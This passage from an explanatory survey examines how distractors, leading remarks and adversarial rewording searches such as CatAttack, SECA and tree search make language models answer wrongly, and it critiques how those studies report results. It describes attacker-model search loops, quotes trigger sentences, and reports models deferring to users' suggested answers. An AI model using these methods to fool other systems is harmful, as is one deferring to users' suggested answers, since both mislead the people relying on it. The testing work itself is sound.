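| Rolls = 3, buns = 3 + 1 = 4, cakes = 4 × 4 = 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| Rolls = 3, buns = 3 + 1 = 4, cakes = 4 × 4 = 2 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Tarts = 4, cakes = 4 × 4 = 1 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The reply that ends in 2 contains an arithmetic error but does not use the distractors. The reply that starts from the number of tarts uses a distractor, and it reaches the right answer only because the numbers of tarts and buns happen to be equal. With only five possible answers, such coincidences are common, and a tester who checked only final answers would miss them.

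Yang and colleagues tested six models on problems with 2 to 5 steps and 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. On five-step problems, as the number of distractors rose from 1 to 15, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. The share of correct final answers fell less. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the unusual arithmetic probably explains part of why scores were low even with one distractor. Adding distractors also lengthens the problem, so the experiment does not separate the effect of irrelevance from that of length.

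The paper summarises the decline with a formula in which the error rate grows roughly as m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rises from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones, which would mean that distractors do more harm when the reasoning is longer. But the formula can't hold over the whole range. With an exponent of 0.49, going from one distractor to fifteen would multiply the error rate by 3.8, but the error rate on five-step problems rose only from 57% to 81%.

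### Training on distractors

GSM-DC can also produce training problems. Yang and colleagues trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps, and repeated the training with different amounts of distraction. The table gives the percentage of new problems on which the model got every step right.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, with distractors | 16 to 22 steps, with distractors | Up to 15 steps, no distractors |
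|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 13.2 | 82.0 |
| Few | 64.8 | 6.9 | 67.3 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 7.2 | 69.4 |
| Many | 78.0 | 18.6 | 82.3 |
| Mixture | 73.2 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on distracting problems of familiar length, without lowering accuracy on clean ones. Training with few distractors helped less and made the model worse at clean problems. On the longest distracting problems, it also did worse than the model trained without distractors. So the benefit depends on more than exposure to distractors, and the paper attributes it to their difficulty.

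The gain shrank on problems longer than those in training, where even the best model solved only 18.6%. Yang and colleagues then added a search that used a second model to score partial solutions and continued only the most promising ones, which raised the success rate to 24.2%. Training and test problems came from the same templates, so the results don't show that the model would be better at ignoring an irrelevant detail, such as a bakery's age, in a problem written in ordinary prose.

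The path and step scores help separate errors in choosing what to calculate from errors in the calculation itself, which accuracy alone does not. On distracting problems of up to 15 steps, the model trained without distractors found the right path 41.3% of the time, and about 13% of those solutions contained an arithmetic error. For a model trained with distractors, the figures were 74.7% and 2%. The paper concludes that irrelevant text disrupts calculation as well as the choice of what to calculate. That is plausible, but the two models were trained differently, and the training itself may have improved the arithmetic.

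### Details that lean towards an answer

Some added details reveal the answer the user expects but give no information about the problem. Suppose Mira's problem ends with "I make it 29." The remark does not change the number of rolls, but a model may defer to the user and answer 29. The suggestion is part of the original question, unlike counter-arguments that a user raises after the model has answered.

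A tester needs three versions of each problem: one that suggests the right value, one that suggests a wrong value and one that is neutral. If a model solves 90% of problems in the neutral version, 80% with a wrong suggestion and 96% with a right one, it is following the user. If it scores 85% with either suggestion, the extra sentence is disturbing it without moving it toward the suggested value. The tester can also look at the wrong answers, since a model that answers 17 after the user suggests 29 has made a mistake but hasn't deferred to the user.

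Yes-or-no questions add a further ambiguity. A model that answers yes to the leading question "She has 29 left, doesn't she?" may be deferring to the user or may simply favour the word "yes". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that the model's verdict, the answer word and its printed position coincide in such questions. Asking about 19 as well as 29 shows whether the model says yes regardless of the number, but not why.

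In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) tested several open and commercial models on yes/no questions. They replaced words with synonyms or opposites, added agreement-seeking expressions, and strengthened those expressions. Many models answered yes more often when the question included an agreement-seeking expression. The models were particularly vulnerable to opposites. Replacing a word with its opposite works much like a control edit because it normally reverses the right answer, as when "Does Mira have more than 15 rolls?" becomes "Does Mira have fewer than 15 rolls?"

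Newer models lean in different directions. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models for yes-or-no answers only about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each question had a neutral version, one with a confident "right?" and one with a tentative "maybe?". Parikh asked about both options each time so that any bias toward one of them cancelled out. The table shows how often the models agreed on average.

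| Wording of the neutral question | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? (only Luna named) | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| Is Luna the better choice? (both names given) | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

When the question named only Luna, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed 4 points more often with "right?" than with the neutral wording, while GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. Claude models showed a similar shift, from 7 points more often for Claude 3 Haiku to 39 points less often for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The newer models seem to resist the tag "right?" rather than the user's opinion. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

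The neutral wording matters almost as much as the tag. The tag "right?" lowers agreement by 17 points compared with "Should I go with Luna?" but by only about 1 point compared with a neutral question that gives both names. A tester who tried only one neutral wording could therefore report strong resistance or almost none from the same models, depending on the wording. Neither cat name is correct, so these changes are not flips, and a "no" may also mean that the model declined to choose.

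Different leanings of this kind may arise at different stages of training. Takayama and colleagues found some of them in models that had only learned to predict text, and later training did not fully remove them. Parikh examined four openly documented training processes and found that in all four, the preference for "maybe?" over "right?" was absent at that early stage but present by the end.

### Patients' messages

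Medicine is a natural place to test these wording changes because patients write emotionally, include irrelevant details and often have their own theory. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive or a negative form, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". Another model classified each answer by the direction of its conclusion about the evidence. Answers to the two forms agreed 72.0% of the time.

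Most of the 28 points of disagreement were noise. When the same positively framed question ran twice, the answers agreed only 76.2% of the time, so the framing accounts for about 4 points. A tester who had not repeated the question would have attributed all 28 to the framing. The effect was larger in conversations where the simulated patient kept pressing the same view over four messages, with agreement falling from 78.4% to 70.7%.

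*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested how well six models diagnosed 1,273 cases from medical exam questions. Accuracy fell markedly in all six when the simulated patient voiced biased beliefs. Using an ordinary conversation instead of a single reply changed accuracy by at most 6 points, so the dialogue format alone does not explain the fall.

The most detailed case involves details that don't suggest any answer. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 cancer patient summaries with questions attached and 147 health questions from Reddit. They excluded cases in which the patient's sex could matter medically. They made nine changes to each text, including swapping the patient's gender, adding exclamations and intensifiers ("colourful" language), adding hedges such as "maybe", and inserting typos or spaces.

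Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times at a temperature of 0.7. A small language model then extracted three yes/no recommendations from each answer: whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or receive a test or other resource. Because the recommendations are binary, any change is a flip wherever a correct answer exists.

All nine changes altered the models' advice on managing at home more often than repeating the original text did. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points averaged over the models. Errors are cases where a model wrongly advised home care after the change but not before, as a share of the cases for which clinicians had supplied an answer.

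| Change to the text | Advice on home care changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, because errors in one direction offset corrections in the other.

However, some of the edits look faulty. The printed example of extra spaces also contains the stray word "male" mid-sentence. In the example of removed gender, a female patient's record still has a gender field, which now reads "male". If such errors were common, they would have inflated the results for those two edits. A repeat at temperature 0 doesn't resolve this, because its table lists a 24% change for the unaltered text, while the description gives 0. The results for capitals and colourful language are easier to trust.

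Colourful or hesitant language might affect doctors as well as models, so *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians, using gender and tone changes. It treated the majority view of three physicians on the original text as the right answer. GPT-4o matched that view 91.7% of the time on the original texts, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%), but its agreement fell by 10.1 percentage points when the language became colourful.

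The follow-up kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. An unchanged recommendation is better evidence that the rewrite was harmless than a tester's own opinion. GPT-4o's accuracy on these cases fell by an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of change, Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, lost only 1.3 points, though it started with the lowest accuracy.

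It does not show that physicians are unaffected by colourful wording. Their accuracy on the selected cases barely changed, but the way those cases were selected made that almost certain. On the full set, physicians' accuracy on tests and referrals was 92.1% for original texts and 84.5% for colourful ones, although the original set included easier examination cases that had no colourful version. No physician saw two versions of the same case, so some of the changed majorities may reflect differences between physicians rather than wording.

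In the 2025 study, the edits tended to make models withhold care, but in the 2026 study most models recommended too much care, and the edits often made this worse. The studies tested different models and some different cases, so a hospital could not predict from either one whether an emotional message would lead its own system to send a patient home or order an unnecessary test.

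## Searching for a wording that fools a model

For the wording changes described so far, a tester writes the edits in advance, applies them to every question and counts the flips. In a search, the tester uses the model's answers to decide what to try next, and stops when the model gives a wrong answer or the search budget runs out. This finds more failures, but they are harder to interpret, because a tester who tries enough wordings will eventually find one that a model gets wrong.

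The table lists the main methods, from the least persistent to the most.

| Method | What the tester needs | Cost per question | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The model's answers and an answer key | One answer per listed wording | Average robustness to those wordings |
| Random variants | The same, plus a program that makes variants | One answer per variant | Average robustness, or a crude worst case if one failure is enough |
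| Revision after each failure | The same, plus a model that revises and usually one that grades | Several model calls per revision, up to a set limit | Worst case within that limit |
| Tree search | The same, plus several answers to every wording | Several model calls per wording, on many branches | Worst case within a larger limit |

A fixed list gives every model the same texts, so results are easy to compare and the tester knows the cost in advance. But a fixed list rarely finds unusual failures. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Adaptive Distraction* that distractions built from fixed templates have limited effect on current models.

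A tester can use random variants, such as 20 versions of Mira's problem with different typos, to measure either kind of robustness. The tester can average the 20 results, or use them as a simple worst-case search by counting the problem as failed if any version fails.

In the third method, a second language model, usually called the attacker, reads the failed attempt and writes another. If the model still answers 19 after the attacker mentions the bakery's age, the attacker might next add "Could the answer be around 29?" The tester needs to see only the model's answers, so this works on commercial models whose internals are secret. Tree search extends this method by keeping several attempts and building on the most promising. The tester has to ask each version several times to find out which are promising, which makes tree search expensive.

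### Universal triggers

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for triggers, short strings of words that cause errors when added to any input. An attacker can reuse a trigger without a new search for each question. The search required full access to the source model because it used the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. For the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, they found triggers on a simple model and tried them on three others whose internals the search had not used, and the triggers transferred to some degree.

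A trigger may work because any odd words in that position would confuse the model. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) checked this on classifiers built from the language model RoBERTa by comparing triggers found by search with random words. Three random words succeeded 4% to 21% of the time, depending on the dataset, while three words found by search succeeded 19% to 46% of the time. The search clearly helped, but without the random words for comparison, it would have seemed responsible for all of the errors.

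### How CatAttack works

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for universal triggers that work on reasoning models solving mathematics problems. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to question thousands of times, so their method, CatAttack, searches on a cheaper source model and then transfers the results:

1. The researchers sample mathematics problems and keep those that the source model, DeepSeek V3, answers correctly.
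2. The attacker, GPT-4o, receives a problem, its correct answer and a record of the attempts that have failed so far. It adds a few words before or after the problem, criticises its own revision and writes a final version.
3. DeepSeek V3 answers this version.
4. A judge model compares the answer with the answer key. If the answer is right, the process returns to step 2, for up to 20 revisions.
5. The researchers try each version that fooled DeepSeek V3 on the target model, DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model.
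6. People check whether the versions that fooled R1 still mean the same as the originals, and solve them independently.

The table shows how many problems were left after each stage. The last two numbers are estimates, because the paper gives only rounded percentages.

| Stage | Problems left |
|---|---|
| Sampled | 2,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 solved the original | 1,618 |
| A revision fooled DeepSeek V3 | 574 |
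| The same revision fooled DeepSeek R1 | 114 |
| The meaning had not changed (about 60%) | about 68 |
| R1's answer was really wrong (about 80% of those) | about 55 |

The search led to a confirmed error by R1 on about 3.4% of the 1,618 problems it started with. The 1,044 problems on which the search failed took more than 20,000 revisions in total.

Faulty revisions may inflate two of the intermediate figures. The 35% success rate on DeepSeek V3 (574 of 1,618) includes an unknown number of them, because people checked only the revisions that also fooled R1. The 20% transfer rate (114 of 574) has the same problem and may be more inflated. A faulty revision can transfer better than a real trick, because if the attacker accidentally changes what a problem asks, both models may solve the new problem correctly and the judge will mark both wrong.

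R1 would also have missed some of the 574 problems in their original wording. Rajeev and colleagues later measured a 1.5% error rate for R1 on other problems. At that rate, R1 would have missed about nine of the 574, and probably more if the search tended to succeed on harder problems.

From the versions that survived the checks, Rajeev and colleagues picked out three sentences that fit at the end of any problem:

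- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

The first two are distractors, but the third suggests an answer. It also resembles an example in the attacker's instructions, "Could x be 3, 5, or 7?", so the search partly rediscovered a trick the researchers had supplied.

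### Did the sentences triple the error rate?

The paper's abstract reports that CatAttack makes a wrong answer more than 300% more likely. The Decoder's *Cat attack on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is* says that simple phrases like the one about cats can triple the error rates of advanced reasoning models. Both claims come from a test in which Rajeev and colleagues added each sentence to 225 new problems. They tested R1 and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs.

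| | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate with no added sentence | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| First sentence (savings) | 1.7 times as high | 1.94 times |
| Second sentence (cats) | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Third sentence (around 175) | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three, as reported | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Any of three tries with no added sentence, if errors are independent | 4.4% | 8.2% |

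The tripling comes from the combined score, which counts a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. The model therefore has three chances to fail, compared with one in the 1.5% baseline. The paper does not calculate the failure rate for three tries without any added sentence. If R1 fails 1.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it fails at least once in three tries with probability 1 − 0.985³ = 4.4%, almost exactly the reported 4.5%. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, slightly more than the reported 8.0%.

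These calculations assume that errors are independent, which makes the chance explanation look stronger than it is. If R1 always failed on the same few problems, asking three times would catch no more failures than asking once, and the proper baseline would stay at 1.5%. The proper baseline is somewhere between 1.5% and 4.4%. Rajeev and colleagues say they ran each problem ten times to measure their baseline, so they could have found the proper one by counting how many problems R1 failed at least once in three of those runs.

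The figures for single sentences are better evidence because they give the model one chance to err with the added sentence and one without it. They suggest that the savings sentence and the suggested answer may reduce R1's accuracy somewhat. But the baseline of 1.5% is only three or four problems out of 225, so doubling it adds only three or four more. These results justify a larger test, but not a warning about reasoning models in general.

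The sentence about cats seems to have had no effect on R1. The paper numbers its example sentences in one table and its results in another, and the cat sentence is number two, which has a result of 1.0. Yet the abstract says this sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. Unless the two tables number the sentences differently, the abstract is wrong. The abstract also calls a tripling, from 1.5% to 4.5%, a 300% increase, but it is a 200% increase.

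The evidence for CatAttack's effect on answer length has a similar gap. When a sentence was added to the question, 16% of R1's answers were more than twice as long as its answer to the original. Answer length also varies when the question stays the same, and the paper doesn't report by how much. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used CatAttack for comparison and found that it did not reliably make models reason for longer.

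Rajeev and colleagues presented a later version at the 2025 COLM conference. In it, they tested more models on 1,000 GSM8K problems and found that some became up to 700% more likely to answer wrongly, according to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*. Three chances can at most triple an error rate, whether or not errors are independent, so they cannot explain a rise that large. However, 700% is the biggest rise among several models, and strong models make few mistakes on school arithmetic, so going from 2 errors in 1,000 to 16 would be enough to produce it. Separate results for each sentence would again be more informative, and the program *CatAttack*, published by the company Collinear AI, prints them. Its example settings run each sentence six times on 1,000 problems.

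### Asking the unchanged question equally often

Every search has the same problem as CatAttack's combined score. A model that errs at random 2% of the time has a 33% chance of failing at least once in 20 tries even if the wording never changes, the same chance as with the 20 rewordings of Mira's problem. Any study that reports the share of questions on which a search succeeded therefore needs a control in which testers ask each unchanged question as many times as they tried revisions of it.

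CatAttack's first stage shows why such a control matters. DeepSeek V3 failed on 35% of the problems within 20 revisions. If errors were independent and the problems equally hard, an error rate of only 2.2% per revision would produce the same figure. V3 had missed 19% of the problems in their original wording, so many of the ones it solved were probably close to the limit of its ability. The attacker's changes may have caused some of the failures, but without a control nobody can tell how many.

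Repeating the question is not always enough. In Collinear AI's example settings, the source model runs at a temperature of 0, where it gives nearly the same answer every time. Repeating the unchanged question 20 times would then produce almost no failures, yet a single harmless edit might make the model get a borderline problem wrong. In that case, the tester should also ask the attacker for 20 revisions without telling it how the earlier ones turned out.

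Suppose a search fools a model on 35% of questions, 20 unguided revisions fool it on 28%, and asking the unchanged question 20 times produces a wrong answer on 10%. Wording then matters a great deal, because unguided revisions raise the failure rate by 18 points, while learning from failures adds only another 7. Reporting only the 35% would overstate the search's contribution, since most of those failures reflect a general weakness in the model.

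### Searching among rephrasings

CatAttack uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses a more sensitive signal on multiple-choice questions, the probability that the model gives to a particular wrong option. If a rewording raises that probability from 0.01% to 1%, the model will still nearly always answer correctly, but the increase shows that the search is moving in the right direction.

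The goal is to find the wording x that maximises

log P(y\* | x),

where y\* is the wrong option that the model considers most likely. The wording must mean the same as the original and read naturally. For the second condition, Liang and colleagues set a limit on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The search did not have to enforce this limit, because rewordings written by a language model are usually fluent anyway.

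SECA starts with the original question and repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-nano writes three rephrasings of each current wording.
2. GPT-4.1-mini compares each one with the original question and rejects any that it judges to have a different meaning.
3. The program measures how likely the tested model is to choose the wrong option, and keeps the rephrasings that raise this probability.
4. The three most effective wordings go into the next round.

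The search ends after 30 rounds, or earlier if the wrong option becomes likely enough, so it can try up to 270 rephrasings of one question. A search on 100 questions took 8 to 16 hours on a graphics processor.

Liang and colleagues used 347 MMLU questions that all the tested models initially got right. They asked each model both the original question and its final rewording up to 30 times each, at a temperature of 1. An attempt counted as a success if the model chose a wrong option and GPT-4.1 judged its explanation false or unfaithful to the question. The table shows the share of questions with at least one success, averaged over 16 subjects.

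| Model and wording | 1 try | 10 tries | 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 7% | 34% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reworded | 29% | 70% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, unchanged | under 1% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reworded | 18% | 25% | 28% |

The rows for unchanged questions are the control that CatAttack lacks. The 83% for Llama 3.1 8B overstates the effect of rewording, because the model also fails on 56% of the same questions when someone asks them 30 times unchanged. GPT-4o-mini almost never fails on the unchanged questions, so nearly all of its 28% comes from the rewording.

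The control also shows how far off the independence formula can be. Llama 3.1 8B fails on an unchanged question 6.6% of the time. If every question had that error rate and the errors were independent, the model would fail at least once in 30 tries on 87% of questions. The real figure is 56%, because the model fails often on some questions and hardly ever on others. Testers should therefore run the control and use the formula only as a warning.

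Liang and colleagues compared SECA with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that uses the model's gradients to choose the characters of a nonsense suffix. Although the gradient method had more access to the model than SECA, it fooled Llama 3.1 8B on only 10% of questions in 30 tries, far fewer than the unchanged questions did. Adding nonsense made the model so much less likely to choose the wrong option that the search never made up the difference. The gradient method ran on a smaller set of questions, so the comparison is a little uneven, but it shows that more access does not guarantee a stronger search.

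One limit of SECA's results is that the search favours any rewording that moves the model towards the wrong option, and a rewording that changes the question can do this very well. The search therefore selects for rewordings that the checker wrongly approves. When two people reviewed a sample of the checker's decisions, one agreed with only 77% of its approvals and the other with only 68%. In one of the paper's own examples, "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" became a question about an "ancient" plant. Being ancient is not the same as being wild, though the answer probably stayed the same.

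The other limit is that the prompt ends just before the answer letter, so the model has to choose an option first and explain it afterwards. SECA does not work on reasoning models, because it requires the answer to appear at a known position, and a model that reasons first may produce any number of tokens before answering. The results cover non-reasoning models from 2025 and earlier that had to answer without working through the question.

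### Tree search

Wang and colleagues' *Adaptive Distraction* first appeared as *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which contains the method and results. The search adds text to multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. For each wrong option, one model writes a passage meant to lead the tested model to choose that option. A question with three wrong options thus gets three branches, and each can branch again.

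The tested model answers every version five times. If it is wrong all five times, the version counts as a success. Otherwise, the search gives the version a value of

V = exp(2/r) / d,

where r is the share of right answers and d is the depth, meaning how many additions the text has accumulated. It then continues from the version with the highest value. At depth 1, a version that the model got right once in five tries has a value of about 22,000, while one that it got right four times has a value of 12. The search therefore almost always builds on whichever text has confused the model most. It drops versions that change the meaning or are more than ten times as long as the original.

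For the question of how coffee affects growth, the search added a sentence saying that some studies suggest too much caffeine in adolescence may weaken bones and affect growth. The answer key still says that coffee has no effect. The added sentence bears directly on the question and supports a wrong answer, so a model swayed by it has given too much weight to a misleading claim rather than failed to ignore an irrelevant distractor.

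Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 84% on the original questions and 32% on the texts the search produced. Merely making the questions longer lowered the average to 76%. Adding a distracting passage that a model wrote in a single attempt, with no search, lowered it to 77%.

However, the 32% score covers only the search's successes, because the search outputs only texts that the source model got wrong five times out of five. Running the search on every question and counting them all would give a different score. A better summary is the share of questions on which the search succeeded, which was 53% for GPT-4o and 56% to 59% for three open models. Even these figures may be too high, because the published algorithm also counts a question as a success if the model already fails it five times in the original wording, and GPT-4o missed about 13% of the original questions.

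Requiring five failures in a row is a sensible guard against chance, because a model that errs 2% of the time would almost never fail all five by accident. The guard is much weaker for a question that the model gets right half the time. The model would fail it five times in a row 3% of the time, so a search over 50 such versions would find at least one run of five failures by chance in about 80% of cases. When GPT-4o-mini answered again the texts that had fooled it during the search, it got 18.5% of them right.

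Huang and colleagues also tested how much the formula for V contributes. The full search succeeded on 59% of questions, compared with 53% when the formula left out the share of right answers. So most of its strength came from trying many leading passages rather than from choosing carefully which one to develop. As with CatAttack, a control with the same number of unguided passages would have made this clear.

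Running the search on 100 questions took about 5 million tokens and cost around $1.40. Huang and colleagues then trained a classifier to pick out questions that would be easy to disturb, which raised the success rate from 59% to 82% and lowered the cost of each successful text by a fifth. This saves an attacker money, but a tester can't take the higher rate as a sign that the model is weaker, because only the choice of questions has changed.

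Telling the models to concentrate on the important parts of the question hardly helped, changing accuracy by between −1.3 and +2.6 points. Shi and colleagues had found that a similar instruction did help with irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems, perhaps because models could safely ignore those sentences, while the searched passages look like evidence.

### Reporting success against the budget

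A single success rate is not very informative, because it depends on how long the search ran. In the SECA results for Llama 3.1 8B, the rewording makes failure about four times as likely with one try, twice as likely with ten and 1.5 times as likely with thirty. The difference in percentage points rises from 22 to 36 and then falls to 27. A researcher who reported only one number of tries and one measure could make the same search look powerful or weak.

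The remedy is to report success at several budgets, for instance after 1, 5, 10 and 20 wordings, and to ask the unchanged question equally often for comparison. This takes almost no extra work, since the tester only has to record the attempt on which the model first failed each question. The tester should also state what is being counted. SECA has one budget for the rephrasings it tries during the search and another for how often it asks the finished wording, and its published results vary only the second. CatAttack counts revisions, each of which takes at least three model calls. When two methods differ this much, it is fairer to compare them by the money or tokens they use.

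The cost of finding a successful wording should include failed searches. If a search costs 2 cents per question and succeeds on one question in ten, each success costs 20 cents. A company deciding whether someone might attack its refund chatbot needs to know the cost per success, plus the cost of testing each wording on the chatbot. Searching on a cheap source model may save little if few of the wordings it finds also fool the chatbot.

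The tester should also ask each successful wording again, using new answers that played no part in the search. Some wordings succeeded because the model happened to make a mistake at that moment, and these will mostly stop working. A complete result might read as follows:

> The search started from 400 questions that the model had answered correctly. It fooled the model on 12% of them within 5 wordings and on 30% within 20. Repeating the unchanged question produced a wrong answer on 3% of them within 5 tries and on 9% within 20. Each of the 120 successful wordings was then tried ten more times, and 70 of them fooled the model in at least half of those tries.

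From these invented figures, a reader could conclude that the model has a weakness on at least 70 of the 400 questions, provided that the wordings kept their meaning. Anyone comparing models would also need to know which model the search used, since the search could exploit that model's particular weaknesses.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because it shows only that one method failed within one budget. *REALISTA*, which proposes a different kind of search, points out that methods like SECA cover only a limited set of rewordings. A model that is not fooled by any of SECA's 270 rephrasings may still fail when a customer words the question differently.

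## Checking that the right answer is still the same

All the tests described so far mark the model's new answer against the original answer key, which is fair only if the change didn't alter the right answer. Suppose a tester adds a remark to Mira's problem, so it reads "Mira buys 4 bags, but 3 of the rolls are badly burnt, and gives 5 rolls to her neighbour." The key still gives 19. A model that answers 16 has also subtracted the 3 burnt rolls, as many people would. The tester would record a flip, although the model calculated correctly and only read the question differently.

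Typos and similar damage are unlikely to change the right answer. Romanou and colleagues had a language model check 100 samples of each kind of change on each benchmark, and three experts labelled 35 samples of each of the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted common words. The changed text kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. Added details that seem to belong to the story are much more likely to change the right answer.

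### Why an added detail looks relevant

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that conversation works because speakers cooperate and listeners count on it. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) lists the four maxims he thought speakers follow: give neither too little nor too much information, say only what you have reason to believe, be relevant, and be clear. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later made the stronger claim that listeners presume whatever a speaker says is relevant enough to be worth the effort of processing it.

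A distractor breaks the maxim of relevance on purpose. *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (2026), which deals with questions about images, includes this in its definition of "Grice-optimal". A question no longer qualifies if someone adds information from the image to it and the answer stays the same. A listener who hears about 3 burnt rolls will wonder why the speaker mentioned them, and the obvious guess is that the burnt rolls don't count.

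School tests follow different conventions from ordinary conversation. Teachers and education researchers add irrelevant details to see whether students can pick out what matters, and students learn to expect this. A chat model has to infer which conventions apply. In October 2024 a blogger gave ChatGPT an arithmetic problem with a misleading detail and warned it that test questions need not follow conversational conventions. ChatGPT then answered correctly. This was one informal trial, and the warning was also a hint, but the result suggests that the model could do the arithmetic and that its difficulty was in interpreting the question.

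### The GSM-NoOp result

That arithmetic problem came from the best-known study of irrelevant details, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The study turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For a second set, GSM-NoOp, it added a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. (Programmers call an instruction that does nothing a "no-op".) Each model's prompt included eight solved GSM8K problems before the question. The table shows some of the results.

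| Model | Right without the added statement | Right with it | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 31.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 62.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest fall as 65%. This matches Phi-3-mini's drop from 83.7% on the original GSM8K problems to 18.0%, so it also includes the effect of changing the names and numbers. The added statement accounts for 62.7 points of that drop.

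Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models turn statements into calculations without understanding them. For example, the models often treated a "discount" as a multiplication whatever the context. They hypothesized more broadly that language models do not reason logically but imitate solution steps from their training data.

The paper prints three of the problems in full, and they differ in how much they leave open to the reader.

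| Added detail | Right answer | Model's answer | Does any reading support the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the kiwis Oliver picked on Sunday were a bit smaller than average | 190 kiwis | 185 (o1-mini and Llama 3 8B) | Only if small kiwis don't count |
| Prices were 10% lower last year | $291 | $261.90 (o1-preview) | No, because the question asks what Liam should pay now |
| The buyers plan to donate 3 of 10 loaves and 2 of 10 muffins | Loaves cost $60 more | $39 more (o1-preview and o1-mini) | Perhaps, because the question makes the donation a condition |

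The answer about last year's prices is clearly wrong. The answer about the loaves is less clearly wrong, because the question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them, and a reader could fairly assume that the condition matters. The kiwi answer falls in between. Smaller kiwis still count as kiwis, but the phrase "but five of them were a bit smaller" sounds like the start of an exception.

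Mirzadeh and colleagues checked their templates in several ways, including reviewing ten samples of each template by hand and looking again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. The second check finds questions with impossible answers but is poor at finding ambiguous ones, because with about 25 models in the study, a question could pass even if 23 of them interpreted it in a way the answer key did not allow.

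### The re-run with checked distractors

In 2026 another group repeated the experiment and added an audit. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had released the GSM-Symbolic data but not the GSM-NoOp questions, so the group had to make its own. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 the three published examples and had it write a distractor for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then labelled each distractor as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labelled only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) as truly irrelevant, even though the group had instructed Claude to avoid ambiguity.

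On all 945 questions, the models lost about as much accuracy as in the original study. On the subset of 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o result matters most because the group used the August 2024 version, which was current when the original paper came out, so later progress in the models can't explain why the effect disappeared.

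One distractor that passed the audit was "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls". One that failed was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", because a solver who sees two prices might take either as valid. Some rejected distractors were much worse, such as one saying that a review had reclassified three of a basketball player's 3-point baskets as 2-pointers, which probably changes the total.

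The re-run is good evidence that ambiguity can produce a fall of the size Mirzadeh and colleagues reported. We can be less sure that it did so in their study, because nobody outside the original team can check what share of their statements were ambiguous. The similar falls on the unfiltered questions suggest that the two sets were alike, but different mixtures of confusing and ambiguous statements could produce the same average fall.

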